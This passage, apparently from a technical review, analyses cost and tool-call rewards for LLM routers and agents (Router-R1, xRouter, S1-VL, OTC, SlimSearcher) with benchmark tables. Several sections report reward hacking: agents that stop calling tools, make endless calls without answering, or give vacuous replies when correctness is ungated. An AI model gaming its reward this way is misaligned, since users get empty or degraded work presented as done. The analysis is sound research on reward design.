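| Largest worker, one call | 29.6% / 20.2 | 35.4% / 17.6 | 27.8% / 20.1 | 27.4% / 20.1 |
| Qwen picks a worker, one call | 30.0% / 20.0 | 34.0% / 17.6 | 26.8% / 20.1 | 26.2% / 20.2 |
| Qwen fine-tuned on answers, no calls | 21.2% / 0 | 16.0% / 0 | 19.8% / 0 | 25.6% / 0 |
| Qwen untrained, no calls | 9.2% / 0 | 12.2% / 0 | 14.0% / 0 | 26.6% / 0 |

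The paper's main results all use α = 0, which removes the cost penalty. Zhang and colleagues found that the policy then converged towards always calling Llama 3.1 70B, an accurate model. The policy can also collapse onto one model when the cost penalty is too small. *AdaptRouter* (2026) subtracts a scaled cost from a quality score that runs from −1 to 1. If the cost weight is too small for differences in cost to matter beside that range of 2, the policy collapses onto the most accurate model.

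Raising α from 0 to 0.6 changed little. Over the four benchmarks, the router got 778 of 2,000 questions right instead of 779, and its average cost fell by 14%. On Natural Questions, the cost fell by less than 1%. At α = 0.7, the average cost was 77% lower than at 0.6, and the number of right answers fell to 544. Raising α to 0.8 made little difference to cost. At 0.9, the average cost fell by another 78%, to less than 6, and the router got 458 questions right.

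### Why the router kept paying at 0.6

By the arithmetic above, a router trained at α = 0.6 should have mostly stopped making expensive calls. Suppose a typical call falls in the middle of the cost range and earns a cost reward of 0.5. On Natural Questions, a router that makes such calls and answers with 38.8% accuracy has an expected reward of 0.46, while one that makes no calls and answers with the untrained model's 9.2% accuracy has an expected reward of 0.64. Zhang and colleagues don't explain why training didn't find the policy of making no calls, so the explanations that follow are inferences from the published formula and results.

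The starting policy probably contributed a lot to this. When Zhang and colleagues asked the untrained Qwen model to pick one worker per question, its costs were within about 1% of those of always calling the largest worker, which suggests that it nearly always picked that worker. Router-R1's prompt also encourages the router to use different models several times. PPO can reinforce only what the policy samples, and rollouts with no calls, or with a call to a small worker, may have been rare because training used each question only about once. The training objective also penalizes the policy for moving far from a reference model.

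The moving cost scale may have helped by giving cheap calls the same cost reward as guesses. As long as nearly all recent rollouts use a large worker, the 5th percentile is the cost of a fairly short reply from that worker. Anything cheaper earns the full cost reward of 1, whether it is a call to an 8B model or no call at all. The more accurate of the two then earns the higher total reward, and that will usually be the call. This could steer a router towards small workers before it learns to guess. It doesn't explain why the router at 0.6 stayed with expensive calls on Natural Questions, because switching to a small worker should also have raised its reward.

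The same scale could keep costs falling once they begin to fall. On a fixed scale, a router that had cut its costs by four-fifths would have little left to save. If Router-R1's record of 1,000 costs holds one cost per rollout, new costs replace the whole record in about 16 training steps. The cheaper calls then fill the whole range from 0 to 1, and the router can gain as much reward from the next saving as from the last.

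When calls are very rare, the formula stops discouraging them. If rollouts without calls enter the record as zeros, and fewer than 5% of recent rollouts make a call, then both percentiles are zero. The program then gives every rollout the neutral cost reward of 0.5, so calls carry no penalty until they are common enough to widen the range. A router could therefore keep making a few calls even at α = 0.9, where almost none are worthwhile by the arithmetic. This could explain why costs never reached zero in the experiments. Withholding the cost reward from rollouts without calls would explain it too.

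### The abrupt change between 0.6 and 0.7

A weighted sum normally produces some abrupt changes. *Models Under SCOPE* (2026) considers a router that picks the model with the highest weighted score on each question, and shows that its choices change only at a finite set of α values. If the questions differ and the router can tell them apart, it switches models at many different values of α, and the total cost falls in small steps. In Router-R1's results, costs fell by 72% to 78% on all four benchmarks over the same interval, so the router probably switched models on most questions at about the same α. This would fit the finding of Lu and colleagues that routers mostly learn which models are good on average.

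Chance could also have contributed. Zhang and colleagues report one result per weight and no repeated runs. With another run, the switch to cheap calls might have appeared at 0.6 or failed to appear at 0.7. *RLCascadeRouter* (2026) trains a separate policy at each of 21 weights, in steps of 0.05, which can locate a jump much more precisely. But its published curve includes only the policies that no other policy beat on both accuracy and cost, so it wouldn't show a weight at which training went badly. *RSI-Router* (2026) retrains Router-R1 with a nine-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 model as the router, but describes the reward only as one for task outcomes, so it doesn't provide another test of the cost weight.

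PopQA is the only benchmark on which the cost term seems to have reduced cost without lowering accuracy. Raising α from 0 to 0.6 cut the cost by 23%, and accuracy rose from 38.4% to 41.4%. That gain is 15 questions out of 500, about one standard error if we treat the two sets of answers as independent, so it may be noise.

But a cost penalty can improve accuracy. *Response-Informed Value Estimation for Cost-Aware Multi-Turn LLM Routing* (2026) tested a different router and found that removing its cost penalty raised spending on calls to 3.2 times the default and lowered accuracy. Router-R1's case studies include the kind of call that a penalty might prevent. A router trained with no cost term had to identify which film's director was born first, *Women He's Undressed* or *The King's Stamp*. Llama 3.1 70B returned both directors' names and birth dates. The router then output that one of the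 birth years was missing and called the same worker again, which returned the same dates. The second call only added cost here, but with a less consistent worker it could also have replaced a right answer with a wrong one.

### One call to the largest worker

Zhang and colleagues conclude that α = 0.6 gives a favorable balance and that, at moderate weights, Router-R1 beats the baselines on both accuracy and efficiency. The first claim holds relative to Router-R1 at α = 0, since cost falls by 14% with almost no loss of accuracy. But the router at 0.6 still costs between four and seven times as much as one call to the largest worker. It gets 778 questions right instead of 601, and whether that justifies the extra cost depends on how much a right answer is worth to the user.

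The second claim depends on the baseline. At α = 0.7, Router-R1 is cheaper and more accurate on all four benchmarks than both a router that copies the best choice for similar past questions and another small trained classifier. It does much worse against an untrained baseline that calls the largest worker once. On HotpotQA and 2WikiMultiHopQA, that baseline is cheaper and more accurate than Router-R1 at either α = 0.7 or 0.8. On PopQA, Router-R1 at 0.7 costs 2% less than the baseline but is 7.4 points less accurate. It is more accurate only on Natural Questions, where it scores 2.2 points higher and costs 60% more.

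Some of these differences are small enough that they could be noise. At α = 0.7, the largest worker leads the router by 12 of 500 questions on HotpotQA and 19 of 500 on 2WikiMultiHopQA. Over all four benchmarks, it leads by 57 of 2,000 questions, or about two standard errors, and its average cost is 28% lower. At α = 0.8, it leads by 86 questions.

The comparison is also slightly unfair to the baseline. In the baseline, the untrained Qwen model writes the final answer from the worker's reply, and an answer that is right but worded differently scores zero on exact match. Router-R1 is trained on exact match, so it can learn the expected wording. Across the seven benchmarks in the main results, its lead at α = 0 is 7.8 points by exact match but only 4.5 by F1, which gives partial credit for overlapping words. Part of the exact-match lead therefore probably comes from better phrasing rather than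 better routing.

One call to the largest worker can cost less than using a router trained to save money, even though that worker has the highest price per token, because a short reply from it can cost less than a long one from a small worker. At α = 0, Router-R1 spends more than seven times as much on Natural Questions as the single call does, but it can make at most four calls. The workers' replies to the router must therefore be nearly twice as long as the reply in the baseline, and longer still if the router usually makes fewer than four calls. Router-R1's workers have instructions to add a brief explanation or useful background, preferably in under 512 tokens.

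On HotpotQA and 2WikiMultiHopQA, a single short call to the largest worker would probably have earned a higher reward at any α than the policy that training produced at 0.7, because it was more accurate and cheaper. It is unclear whether the router could have found this policy. The router writes its own queries, so it could have asked for just a name or a date, but the workers' standing instructions call for more than that, and no published example shows the router trying to shorten a reply. The cost weight changed which worker the router called, and perhaps how often, but changing the workers' prompt might have saved as much without any training.

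### Guessing or escalating

The router might have learned to keep costs low at high α by guessing, from memory or from a weak worker's first reply. Or it might have learned to try a small worker first and escalate to a large one when the small one fails, which is how Zhang and colleagues interpret their results.

The strongest sign of guessing comes from 2WikiMultiHopQA. Accuracy there is 23.6% at α = 0.7, 20.2% at 0.8 and 25.2% at 0.9, so the cheapest router is the most accurate of these, although its lead over the router at 0.7 is only eight questions. The untrained model gets 26.6% with no calls, about the same as with help from the largest worker. Many of the questions probably name their own possible answers, as in the case studies that ask about two films, where a random choice is right half the time. Calls can still help, since the router at α = 0 gets 43.4%, but the routers at 0.7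 and above lost that gain and did no better than the untrained model without calls.

On HotpotQA, the fine-tuned Qwen model scores 19.8% with no calls, and the router scores 18.6% at α = 0.9. On these two benchmarks, the calls at α = 0.9 added nothing measurable to what the small model could learn to answer by itself. They seem to have been more useful on questions about single facts, where the router at α = 0.9 beats the fine-tuned model by 3.2 points on Natural Questions and 7.4 on PopQA.

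The router's average cost at α = 0.9 was above 5 on every benchmark, so it was still calling workers. That average could come from a short, cheap call on every question or an expensive call on a few. We could tell which from the number of calls per question at each weight, but Zhang and colleagues plot call counts only for their default setting of α = 0. At that setting, the router makes more calls on benchmarks whose questions need several facts than on those whose questions need one.

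The evidence for escalation is three case studies from a router trained with a cost term. One question asks for the radiographic term for the dense bone of a tooth socket. The router sends it to Llama 3.1 8B, which replies "lamina dura", and the router gives that answer. Another asks where the father of the Inca ruler Topa Inca Yupanqui died. The 8B model has no information, so the router sends the same question to the 70B model and gets the right answer, Cusco. The router handles the third question, the one about *Maker of Men*, the same way. Without a cost term, the router sends the three published examples straight to the 70B model.

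These examples show that the router can escalate, but not how often it does. All of them end in a right answer, and Zhang and colleagues don't say which α produced them. The cost table does allow a rough upper limit. If an escalated question costs about as much as the average question at α = 0, the router could have escalated at most 17% to 21% of questions at α = 0.7, and 4% to 5% at α = 0.9, even if all its calls to small workers had been free. Yet at α = 0.7 it got 68% to 76% of questions wrong. Regular escalation is therefore much more plausible at α = 0.6, where the router spent enough to allow it, than at the weights that produced the large savings.

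The workers' prompt also makes the router's decision easier. It instructs a worker that can't help to report this and direct the router to other models. The 8B model does so in the *Maker of Men* example, and the router only has to follow the suggestion. If a small worker gives a confident wrong answer instead, the router gets no such cue, and the cost term rewards it for accepting the answer.

Escalation saves money but takes longer, because the second call can't start until the first has failed. *Dynamic Model Routing and Cascading for Efficient LLM Inference*, a 2026 survey, notes that routers such as Router-R1 can make several calls per query, which adds latency. Zhang and colleagues list this among their system's limitations. Their reward has no term for time, so a slow series of calls to small models gets the same reward as one quick call that costs the same and produces the same answer.

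## xRouter: no reward for a wrong answer, less for an expensive right one

Router-R1's weighted sum rewards low cost even when the answer is wrong. xRouter, which Salesforce AI Research released in 2025, gives no reward for a wrong answer and reduces the reward for a right answer as its cost rises. Its router is Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. For each question, the router either answers or writes a tool call that names a worker, with optional instructions and sampling settings. A separate program sends the call, handles timeouts and retries, and returns the reply. The router can then write its own answer using the reply, or make a special call that submits one worker's reply unchanged. The router has at most three turns.

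In most of the evaluations, the router could choose among twelve workers: GPT-5, GPT-5-mini, GPT-5-nano, GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3, o3-pro, o4-mini, GPT-OSS-120B, GPT-OSS-20B, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite.

### What a failed attempt costs

xRouter uses the gated reward

R = success × (K − λC)

where success is 1 or 0 and C is the total cost of the calls. Qian and colleagues track cost per turn and per episode, because a series of frugal decisions can still add up to an expensive episode.

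The xRouter paper doesn't give a value for the bonus K or for the optional cap that scales the cost, so readers can't work out how much reward a wrong answer loses compared with a right one at a given λ. If C runs from 0 to 1, K must be above 3 for λC to stay below K at λ = 3.

The paper states that failed attempts "still incur cost and result in zero reward", and gives three examples: wrong answers from expensive models, redundant calls, and missed chances for the router to answer directly. Under the formula, only the wrong answers are sure to score zero, whatever they cost. A wrong answer after a five-cent call to GPT-5 scores 0, and so does a wrong answer the router gives without calling another model. The program logs the five cents, but they don't affect the reward. A right answer that follows a redundant call earns K − λC, which is less than the maximum but normally well above zero.

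A failed call does reduce the reward if the rollout still succeeds. If the router gets a useless reply from GPT-5-nano and then the right answer from GPT-5, C includes both calls. So the statement is true only of failed calls in successful rollouts.

In the system's model card, Qian and colleagues instead write the reward in the additive form, as quality minus λ times normalized cost. With that formula, the cost of a failed rollout's calls would lower its reward. They probably used the gated formula, since the paper's method section describes the gate at length and the card also gets the name of the training algorithm wrong.

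### Teaching the router when to answer alone

The training questions come from Reasoning360, a collection of reasoning problems in several formats. Qian and colleagues estimated each question's difficulty from how often Qwen3-32B solved it, then sampled from easy, medium and hard tiers. They also added small talk, simple retrieval and factual lookups, which the router can safely handle itself. They warn that without such questions, the router may learn to delegate too much.

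xRouter's training data, unlike Router-R1's prompt, gives each worker's cost along with its description. Qian and colleagues periodically changed the list of workers and perturbed the prices to keep the router from memorizing which workers are expensive. They report no test of whether this worked. A simple test would be to double one worker's listed price after training and count how many calls move to other workers.

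### How much λ can matter in training

Qian and colleagues trained the router with the algorithm from *DAPO* (2025), a variant of GRPO that lets updates raise the probability of unlikely choices further and discards questions whose rollouts are all right or all wrong. Discarding all-right groups makes sense when every right answer earns the same reward, because those groups then give no training signal. With xRouter's reward, though, an all-right group shows which route was cheapest. The published filter goes by correctness, so if they kept it unchanged, they discarded the groups from which the router would learn to answer easy questions itself. They don't say whether they changed it.

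Keeping those groups would not give λ any effect in them, because DAPO, like GRPO, divides by the standard deviation, which cancels λ. All-wrong groups have no effect under a gated reward. So λ has an effect only on questions that the router sometimes gets right and sometimes wrong.

Even there, the influence can be modest. For example, suppose K = 1 and a group has four wrong answers, two right answers that cost 0.01 and two that cost 0.10. At λ = 1, the cheap right answers get an advantage of 1.09 and the expensive ones 0.90. At λ = 3, they get 1.29 and 0.66, so training still reinforces the expensive route, but less strongly. Three routers trained at λ = 1, 2 and 3 should therefore be fairly similar, and they are on most benchmarks.

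### Three cost weights

The table gives accuracy and average cost per question in US cents. The last three columns show models that routed without router training. The averages weight each benchmark equally.

| Benchmark | λ = 1 | λ = 2 | λ = 3 | GPT-5-nano as router | GPT-5 as router | Qwen2.5-7B untrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minerva | 25% / 0.31 | 28% / 0.26 | 24% / 0.28 | 22% / 0.14 | 22% / 2.36 | 23% / 0.76 |
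| MATH-500 | 93% / 0.33 | 94% / 0.22 | 91% / 0.29 | 94% / 0.13 | 97% / 2.12 | 74% / 0.46 |
| Olympiad Bench | 81% / 0.46 | 83% / 0.32 | 80% / 0.41 | 82% / 0.18 | 84% / 2.87 | 57% / 0.49 |
| AIME 2024 | 81% / 0.91 | 74% / 0.68 | 78% / 1.00 | 77% / 0.41 | 89% / 5.75 | 19% / 0.85 |
| AMC 2023 | 91% / 0.58 | 92% / 0.58 | 90% / 0.51 | 87% / 0.40 | 94% / 3.59 | 48% / 0.38 |
| Codeforces | 50% / 1.29 | 52% / 1.11 | 51% / 1.30 | 49% / 0.52 | 51% / 1.56 | 28% / 1.65 |
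| Code-Contests | 58% / 1.37 | 65% / 1.24 | 64% / 1.16 | 64% / 0.63 | 64% / 1.45 | 18% / 2.72 |
| HumanEval+ | 92% / 0.24 | 93% / 0.21 | 91% / 0.24 | 94% / 0.10 | 95% / 2.14 | 45% / 0.23 |
| Average | 71.4% / 0.69 | 72.6% / 0.58 | 71.1% / 0.65 | 71.1% / 0.31 | 74.5% / 2.73 | 39.0% / 0.94 |

Training raised the 7B model's average accuracy from 39% to between 71% and 73% and cut its cost by 27% to 39%. It is unknown how much of the saving comes from the cost term, because there is no variant with λ = 0. A router rewarded only for correct answers might also have spent less than the untrained one by making fewer unnecessary calls.

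Raising λ from 1 to 2 lowered cost on seven of the eight benchmarks. Raising it to 3 increased cost on six of them, by 12% on average, and lowered accuracy on seven. On AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, the λ = 3 router cost 47% more than the λ = 2 router.

On a second set of benchmarks, λ = 3 had more of the expected effect. The comparison here is with single models used without a router. MT-Bench scores are out of ten, and the LiveBench costs appear to be in dollars for the whole benchmark.

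| Benchmark | λ = 1 | λ = 2 | λ = 3 | GPT-5-mini alone | GPT-5 alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiveCodeBench v5 | 63.4% / 0.78 | 67.7% / 0.72 | 42.3% / 0.64 | 28.3% / 0.67 | 17.6% / 4.96 |
| GPQA Diamond | 71.2% / 0.49 | 71.7% / 0.45 | 60.6% / 0.13 | 76.8% / 0.45 | 85.9% / 3.37 |
| AIME 2025 | 76.7% / 1.05 | 76.7% / 1.54 | 50.0% / 0.86 | 83.3% / 1.15 | 73.3% / 4.82 |
| MT-Bench | 8.02 / 0.71 | 7.98 / 0.70 | 8.32 / 0.60 | 9.30 / 0.48 | 9.30 / 3.32 |
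| IFEval | 77.8% / 0.057 | 78.4% / 0.057 | 80.6% / 0.050 | 90.4% / 0.055 | 94.8% / 0.37 |
| LiveBench | 57.0 / $6.42 | 57.0 / $6.41 | 61.4 / $7.87 | 78.6 / $6.58 | 83.9 / $35.86 |

Going from λ = 2 to λ = 3 cut the cost of GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, by 71% and accuracy by 11 points. GPQA is multiple choice, which weakens the gate's protection of expensive calls. On LiveCodeBench the same change saved only 10% and lowered accuracy by 25 points, so the router seems to have become worse rather than more economical. (The paper's text lists λ = 3 as the best setting on LiveCodeBench, but its table shows the best result at λ = 2.) On AIME 2025, λ = 2 cost 46% more than λ = 1 for the same 23 right answers out of 30.

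Qian and colleagues suggest that extreme values of λ constrain spending too rigidly, and that training then shifts costs unpredictably to preserve accuracy. They may be right, but it's hard to tell with only one router reported for each value of λ. If λ acts only through mixed groups, differences between training runs could easily be as large as its effect.

### Against one model or an untrained router

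The paper's main comparison is with a system that uses GPT-5 as an untrained router. That system costs nearly five times as much on average as xRouter at λ = 2 and scores two points higher. Qian and colleagues report savings of up to 80%, which fits these averages.

GPT-5-nano, used as an untrained router, is much harder to beat. It matches the average accuracy of the λ = 3 router at less than half the cost, and it is cheaper than the λ = 2 router on every benchmark. The λ = 2 router is 1.5 points more accurate on average, but half of that lead comes from Minerva, where untrained Qwen3-8B scores 42% and GPT-5 scores 22%. Minerva scores probably depend more on how a model formats its answer than on whether it can solve the problem.

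According to Qian and colleagues, GPT models used as routers mostly answer directly and rarely call other models. The GPT-5-nano column is therefore close to the results of using GPT-5-nano alone, which is also one of xRouter's twelve worker models.

When it answers alone, GPT-5-mini, another of the workers, scores higher than the λ = 2 router on five of the six benchmarks in the second table. It is also cheaper on four of those five, and costs 3% more on the fifth, LiveBench.

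The exception is LiveCodeBench, where xRouter at λ = 2 scores 23 points above the best single model. But the single-model results there look unreliable. GPT-5 scores 17.6%, far below the older GPT-4.1 at 44.8%, and DeepSeek-R1 scores 6.1%. DeepSeek-R1 also scores 19.7% on GPQA Diamond, which is worse than random guessing. Output limits or answer parsing may have lowered the scores of models that reason at length. If so, part of xRouter's lead comes from the test setup.

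Qian and colleagues also compare systems by "cost utility", which is accuracy divided by cost. On AIME 2025, GPT-OSS-20B got 4 of 30 answers right and the λ = 1 router got 23, but GPT-OSS-20B's cost utility was more than four times as high. They acknowledge that models with a high cost utility are often not accurate enough to be useful.

Two later papers ran xRouter, and it did poorly in both. In *Models Under SCOPE*, it answered 57.9% of a mixed set of questions correctly for $1.01, compared with 57.1% for $0.65 when picking at random from the paper's own pool of models. On a harder set, xRouter got 30.6% for $1.16, while always picking the cheapest model got 38.4% for $0.46. xRouter chose from a different pool, so these figures don't isolate the effect of its routing policy.

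Cui, Xie and colleagues (2026) tested 22 systems on 13 benchmarks with one common setup in *Uno-Orchestra*. xRouter averaged about 54% at 25 cents per question, and Claude Opus alone averaged 74% at $5.58. On MATH-500, xRouter scored 76%, compared with 91% to 94% in its own paper. The shared pool contained newer models such as GPT-5.4, so weak workers probably don't explain the lower score. xRouter may have chosen badly among workers it had never seen, or it may have been poorly suited to the new setup. The second explanation is plausible because Router-R1 scored only 12% on coding tasks in the same comparison, at a twentieth of a cent per question.

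### Which workers it calls

The trained router mainly alternates between answering directly and writing its own answer from workers' replies. Qian and colleagues don't break this down by λ, so we can't tell whether a higher weight led to more direct answers. The router most often calls GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and GPT-OSS-20B, and on some benchmarks it spreads its calls over as many as seven workers. Untrained Qwen routers send more than three-quarters of their calls to GPT-5, which is the most expensive pattern. The shift away from it is the best evidence that training changed how the router chooses.

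xRouter almost never submits a worker's reply unchanged, and neither do the untrained models. Qian and colleagues think models prefer to construct their own answers, and note that passing a reply on would save computation. The reward does little to encourage passing replies on, because it doesn't penalize the tokens the router uses for rewriting. On IFEval, which checks whether a text follows exact instructions, xRouter costs about as much as GPT-5-mini would and scores 12 points lower at λ = 2. The gap could easily come from having a 7B model rewrite a stronger model's text.

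When Qian and colleagues added models such as Kimi K2 and Qwen3-Coder-480B to the pool, the λ = 2 router's accuracy held steady or rose on four benchmarks, but its costs rose too because it picked stronger, more expensive workers. They count the result as robustness but also warn of instability. A cost weight tuned on one pool may therefore not hold spending down on another.

The router may also be choosing partly by name. Qian and colleagues varied prices and the list of workers in training, but they did not hide the workers' names, so a tool call still names a model such as GPT-5. Cui and colleagues replaced the names with numbers that they reshuffled for every episode. When they trained a version with the names visible, cost per question rose from 16 to 82 cents, and accuracy rose by less than a point in each domain. A router seems to learn easily to favor models with a reputation for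 being expensive.

### What training did not produce

Qian and colleagues had hoped the router would learn to switch workers after a bad reply, query several in parallel, or refine an answer over several calls. Instead, it only learned to read the question, pick a model and format the reply. They attribute this to a lack of exploration during reinforcement learning, because once the router finds a simple strategy that works reasonably well, it gets little reward for trying a complicated one that usually fails at first.

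xRouter's settings probably contributed. To control cost and latency, xRouter disabled simultaneous calls to several workers and chains of dependent calls. If those limits applied during training, parallel queries and repeated refinement had almost no chance to appear. The reward also favors a single good call. If one worker is right nine times in ten, a second opinion can raise the expected reward by at most a tenth of K, before its cost is subtracted from the reward for every correct answer.

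The choice of starting model mattered. Qwen2.5-7B could learn to route, but Qwen2.5-3B failed in early trials. Models with three billion parameters aren't always too small, since Router-R1 trained a Qwen2.5 model of that size on factual questions with a different algorithm. Qwen3-4B, a newer model, continued to reason at length on its own even when trained to call other models. The cost term may have encouraged this, since it penalizes calls but not the router's own reasoning.

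Live calls to commercial models made training slow, expensive and unstable, with timeouts and rate limits at busy times. Such faults harm learning under a gated reward, because the router scores zero for a sensible choice if a good worker times out and the rollout fails. Qian and colleagues propose training on stored replies instead of live calls, and showing the router examples of complicated strategies before reinforcement learning begins.

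Cui and colleagues did roughly that with the same starting model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. They first trained it on 61,201 successful examples from stronger models. Many of these examples split a task into parts and send each to a different worker. Then they used reinforcement learning on 2,976 questions that the stronger models had failed. Their main reward formula is gated on correctness like xRouter's, except that a well-formed plan that ends in a wrong answer can still earn a bonus of up to 0.10. Average accuracy rose from 48% to 61% with the examples alone and to 77% after the full training, while cost fell from 18 to 10 cents per question.

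They also trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct this way. After training on the examples, it nearly matched the 7B router, though it gained less from reinforcement learning. So a small Qwen3 model can learn to delegate after it trains on examples of delegation. xRouter's reward failed to produce this behavior, and demonstrations might have helped more than a different cost weight.

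## Penalties on tool calls that taught agents to stop calling tools

When a router spends less, it can be hard to tell whether it found a cheaper route or stopped trying to answer the question. A collapse is easier to detect in agents penalized for each tool call, because their call count falls to near zero. *S1-VL* (ScienceOne AI, 2026) describes such a collapse. The model, also called S1-VL, has 32 billion parameters and answers questions about scientific images. It can write Python code to crop, enlarge or annotate an image, look at the result and continue reasoning, for up to eight rounds.

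### A full efficiency score for no calls

The original reward for training the model to use this tool was

R = 0.5 × accuracy + 0.3 × consistency + 0.2 × tool efficiency

Accuracy was 1 or 0. Consistency was the average of two judgments of whether the reasoning supported the answer and whether the last cropped image contained enough information to answer the question. Tool efficiency was 1 for zero or one call and fell from the second call onward. Under this reward, the policy converged on never calling the tool.

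The efficiency term can't fully explain the collapse, because it gave one call the same score as none. The consistency term, which was meant to measure quality, in effect penalized the first call. ScienceOne AI explains that a rollout with no calls could get a high consistency score more easily because it had no crop to judge. If a bad crop halves the consistency score, it lowers the reward by 0.15. An agent whose crops fail half the time would then lose an average of 0.075 per question by using the tool, and would need 15 more percentage points of accuracy to compensate.

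The revised reward is

R = 0.5 × accuracy + 0.3 × consistency + 0.1 × tool efficiency + 0.1 × bonus

The bonus is 1 if the rollout makes at least one call. Tool efficiency is now 0 for no calls, and for n calls it is ½(1 + cos((n − 1)π/7)), which falls from 1 at one call to 0 at eight. Together, the last two terms add 0 for no calls, 0.20 for one, 0.195 for two, 0.14 for five and 0.10 for eight.

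ScienceOne AI plots the reward during training under both formulas. It describes the curves for the revised formula as more stable and concludes that the policy no longer collapses. But the two formulas put rewards on different scales, and a policy that never calls a tool can also earn a steady reward. The number of tool calls per question would be more direct evidence.

The revision also overcorrects. One call now adds 0.20 to the reward on every question, while a bad crop subtracts at most 0.15, so a useless call still raises the reward. This probably did little harm in S1-VL, whose training questions for this stage were selected from tool-use data. Without this stage, accuracy on HRBench-4K, a test of fine detail in large images, was 86.4% instead of 91.4%. On a mix of easy and hard questions, the same bonus would teach an agent to call the tool whether or not it helps.

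### Free calls and no answers

A reward that doesn't penalize extra calls can cause the opposite failure. In *One Policy Is Enough*, Dariani, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B to answer chemistry questions using tools that look up compounds and calculate their properties. Each question comes with a reference list of two to six calls, with an average of 3.15. One version of the reward measured only recall, the share of reference calls that the model made with the right arguments.

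After 100 training steps, the model made 18.33 calls per question, and half of them repeated a tool it had already used. Its recall of the right tools was 98%, but only 20% of its calls were to tools the question needed. In 97% of episodes, it used up its budget without answering. The recall reward did not depend on the answer, so the model lost no reward by failing to give one, and each further call was another chance to call a tool the question needed.

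Dariani and colleagues fixed this by replacing recall with F1, which combines recall and precision. Precision is the share of the model's calls that are on the list. If the list has three calls, a rollout that makes all three and 15 others has a recall of 1 but an F1 of 0.29. A rollout that makes two of the three and nothing else has a recall of 0.67 and an F1 of 0.80. With three different F1 rewards, the model averaged between 3.06 and 3.16 calls and always finished. F1 also rules out the S1-VL collapse, since a rollout with no calls scores 0. But F1 requires a list of the right calls for every training question.

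### Multiplying correctness by efficiency

Most agents train on questions that come with a reference answer but no reference list of tool calls. For such questions, Wang, Qian and colleagues (2025) introduced a form of gated reward in *OTC* (optimal tool calls) that multiplies correctness by a score for tool efficiency. They had first tried adding the two, but the model could then raise its reward by making fewer calls without answering correctly. Su and colleagues name OTC as the most relevant earlier work for ToolOrchestra.

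The version of OTC for PPO scores a rollout with m calls as

cos(mπ / (2m + c))

where c is the maximum number of calls. With a maximum of four, right answers earn 1, 0.87, 0.71, 0.59 and 0.50 as the number of calls rises from zero to four. By the arithmetic of gated rewards, one call is worth making if it raises the chance of a right answer by a factor of more than 1.15, for example from 40% to above 46%.

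The version for GRPO compares m with n, the fewest calls used in any correct answer to the same question so far in training. If n is above zero, the score is sin(mπ / (m + n)), which is 1 at n calls, 0.87 at 2n and 0.71 at 3n. If a rollout has answered the question correctly with no calls, n is zero and the cosine formula applies.

Wang and colleagues tested the rewards on agents that search for facts. With a seven-billion-parameter model on Natural Questions, the PPO version cut searches from 3.28 to 1.04 per question, while accuracy fell only from 44.9% to 44.6%. With a three-billion-parameter model, searches fell from 1.74 to 1.01 and accuracy fell from 40.3% to 35.5%, probably because the smaller model could answer fewer questions without searching.

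Even with multiplication, an agent can stop making calls it needs. On Bamboogle, a small set of questions that each require several facts, the seven-billion-parameter model trained with the GRPO version averaged 0.78 searches and got 25.0% right. The baseline, trained only for correctness, averaged 3.64 searches and got 37.5% right. The agent trained with the PPO version averaged 1.83 searches and got 39.1% right, so it was possible to cut searches without losing accuracy.

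Wang and colleagues also propose a measure called tool productivity, which is correct answers divided by tool calls. Like the cost utility in the xRouter paper, it can hide a loss of accuracy. In a preliminary test on AIME 2024, OTC raised productivity from 13.4 to 33.3 while accuracy fell from 26.7% to 20.0%. A later version of the paper, *Acting Less is Reasoning More! Teaching Language Model to Act Efficiently*, keeps the measure but says accuracy holds up especially well for larger models.

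### Measuring waste against the cheapest success

SlimSearcher, by Xie and colleagues, applies the same idea to web research, where an agent may make dozens of calls. For each right answer, it measures how far the number of calls, C, exceeds the lowest number among right answers to the same question, C_min:

δ = (C − C_min) / C_min

It then turns the excess into a score:

tool score = 2e^(−δ) / (e^(−δ) + 1)

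The successful rollout with the fewest calls scores 1, and one with twice as many scores 0.54. Two extra calls lower the score to 0.54 if the minimum was two, but only to 0.95 if it was 20. Extra calls on hard questions are therefore penalized less, without anyone rating the questions' difficulty. The program computes a second score in the same way from the number of tokens the agent writes, and multiplies the two scores. Otherwise, an agent could avoid the penalty by replacing calls with long reasoning.

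Xie and colleagues removed parts of this reward in turn. The table shows accuracy and the average number of tool-call rounds for agents built on Qwen3-30B-A3B.

| Training | XBench-DeepSearch | BrowseComp | GAIA | Humanity's Last Exam |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised only | 74.0% / 13.4 | 30.9% / 65.5 | 66.5% / 24.5 | 25.9% / 27.9 |
| Full reward | 77.0% / 10.9 | 32.8% / 47.2 | 69.9% / 20.1 | 27.8% / 19.5 |
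| No efficiency scores | 78.0% / 15.5 | 33.9% / 74.1 | 64.1% / 25.4 | 28.3% / 31.1 |
| No correctness gate | 44.0% / 1.4 | 0.7% / 0.2 | 13.6% / 0.07 | 12.4% / 1.2 |

Without the gate, the agent almost stopped using tools. On GAIA, a set of tasks for general assistants, it made about one call per 14 questions. Xie and colleagues describe its replies as immediate and vacuous, but it wrote more than 4,000 tokens per question on GAIA, so it seems to have reasoned at length instead of searching.

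This test removes correctness from the reward altogether. Because the reward is a product, deleting the correctness gate leaves only the two efficiency scores, and the best policy is then to do as little as possible. The result doesn't show how an additive reward that still counts correctness would have performed. Wang and colleagues provide better evidence on that point, because they tried an additive reward and found it unstable and worse than the product, though they give no numbers.

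Training with the efficiency scores cut rounds by 21% to 37% compared with training without them. Accuracy fell by about one point or less on three benchmarks and rose by almost six points on GAIA.

### Budgets that grow with the task

Another way to protect necessary calls is to charge nothing until the agent exceeds a budget. Abdelaziz, Munawar and colleagues (2026), in *Synthesize and Reward*, trained agents on 20 live servers that imitate services such as banking, email and travel booking. Part of their reward is for covering the steps of a reference solution, which, as in the chemistry study, encourages extra calls. To counter this, they set a budget B from the number of calls in the reference solution, g, and penalize only the calls above it:

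B = g + ⌈0.5g⌉

penalty = 0.5 × max(0, calls − B) / B

The brackets mean rounding up. A task with four reference calls has a budget of six, so the fifth and sixth calls add no penalty. Nine calls exceed the budget by half, so the penalty is 0.25. The penalty has a weight of 0.15 in the total reward, so those three extra calls lower the reward by about 0.04, while missing one of the four required steps lowers it by 0.125. An agent that went from six calls to none would not reduce its penalty, which is already zero, and would lose all its credit for covering the steps.

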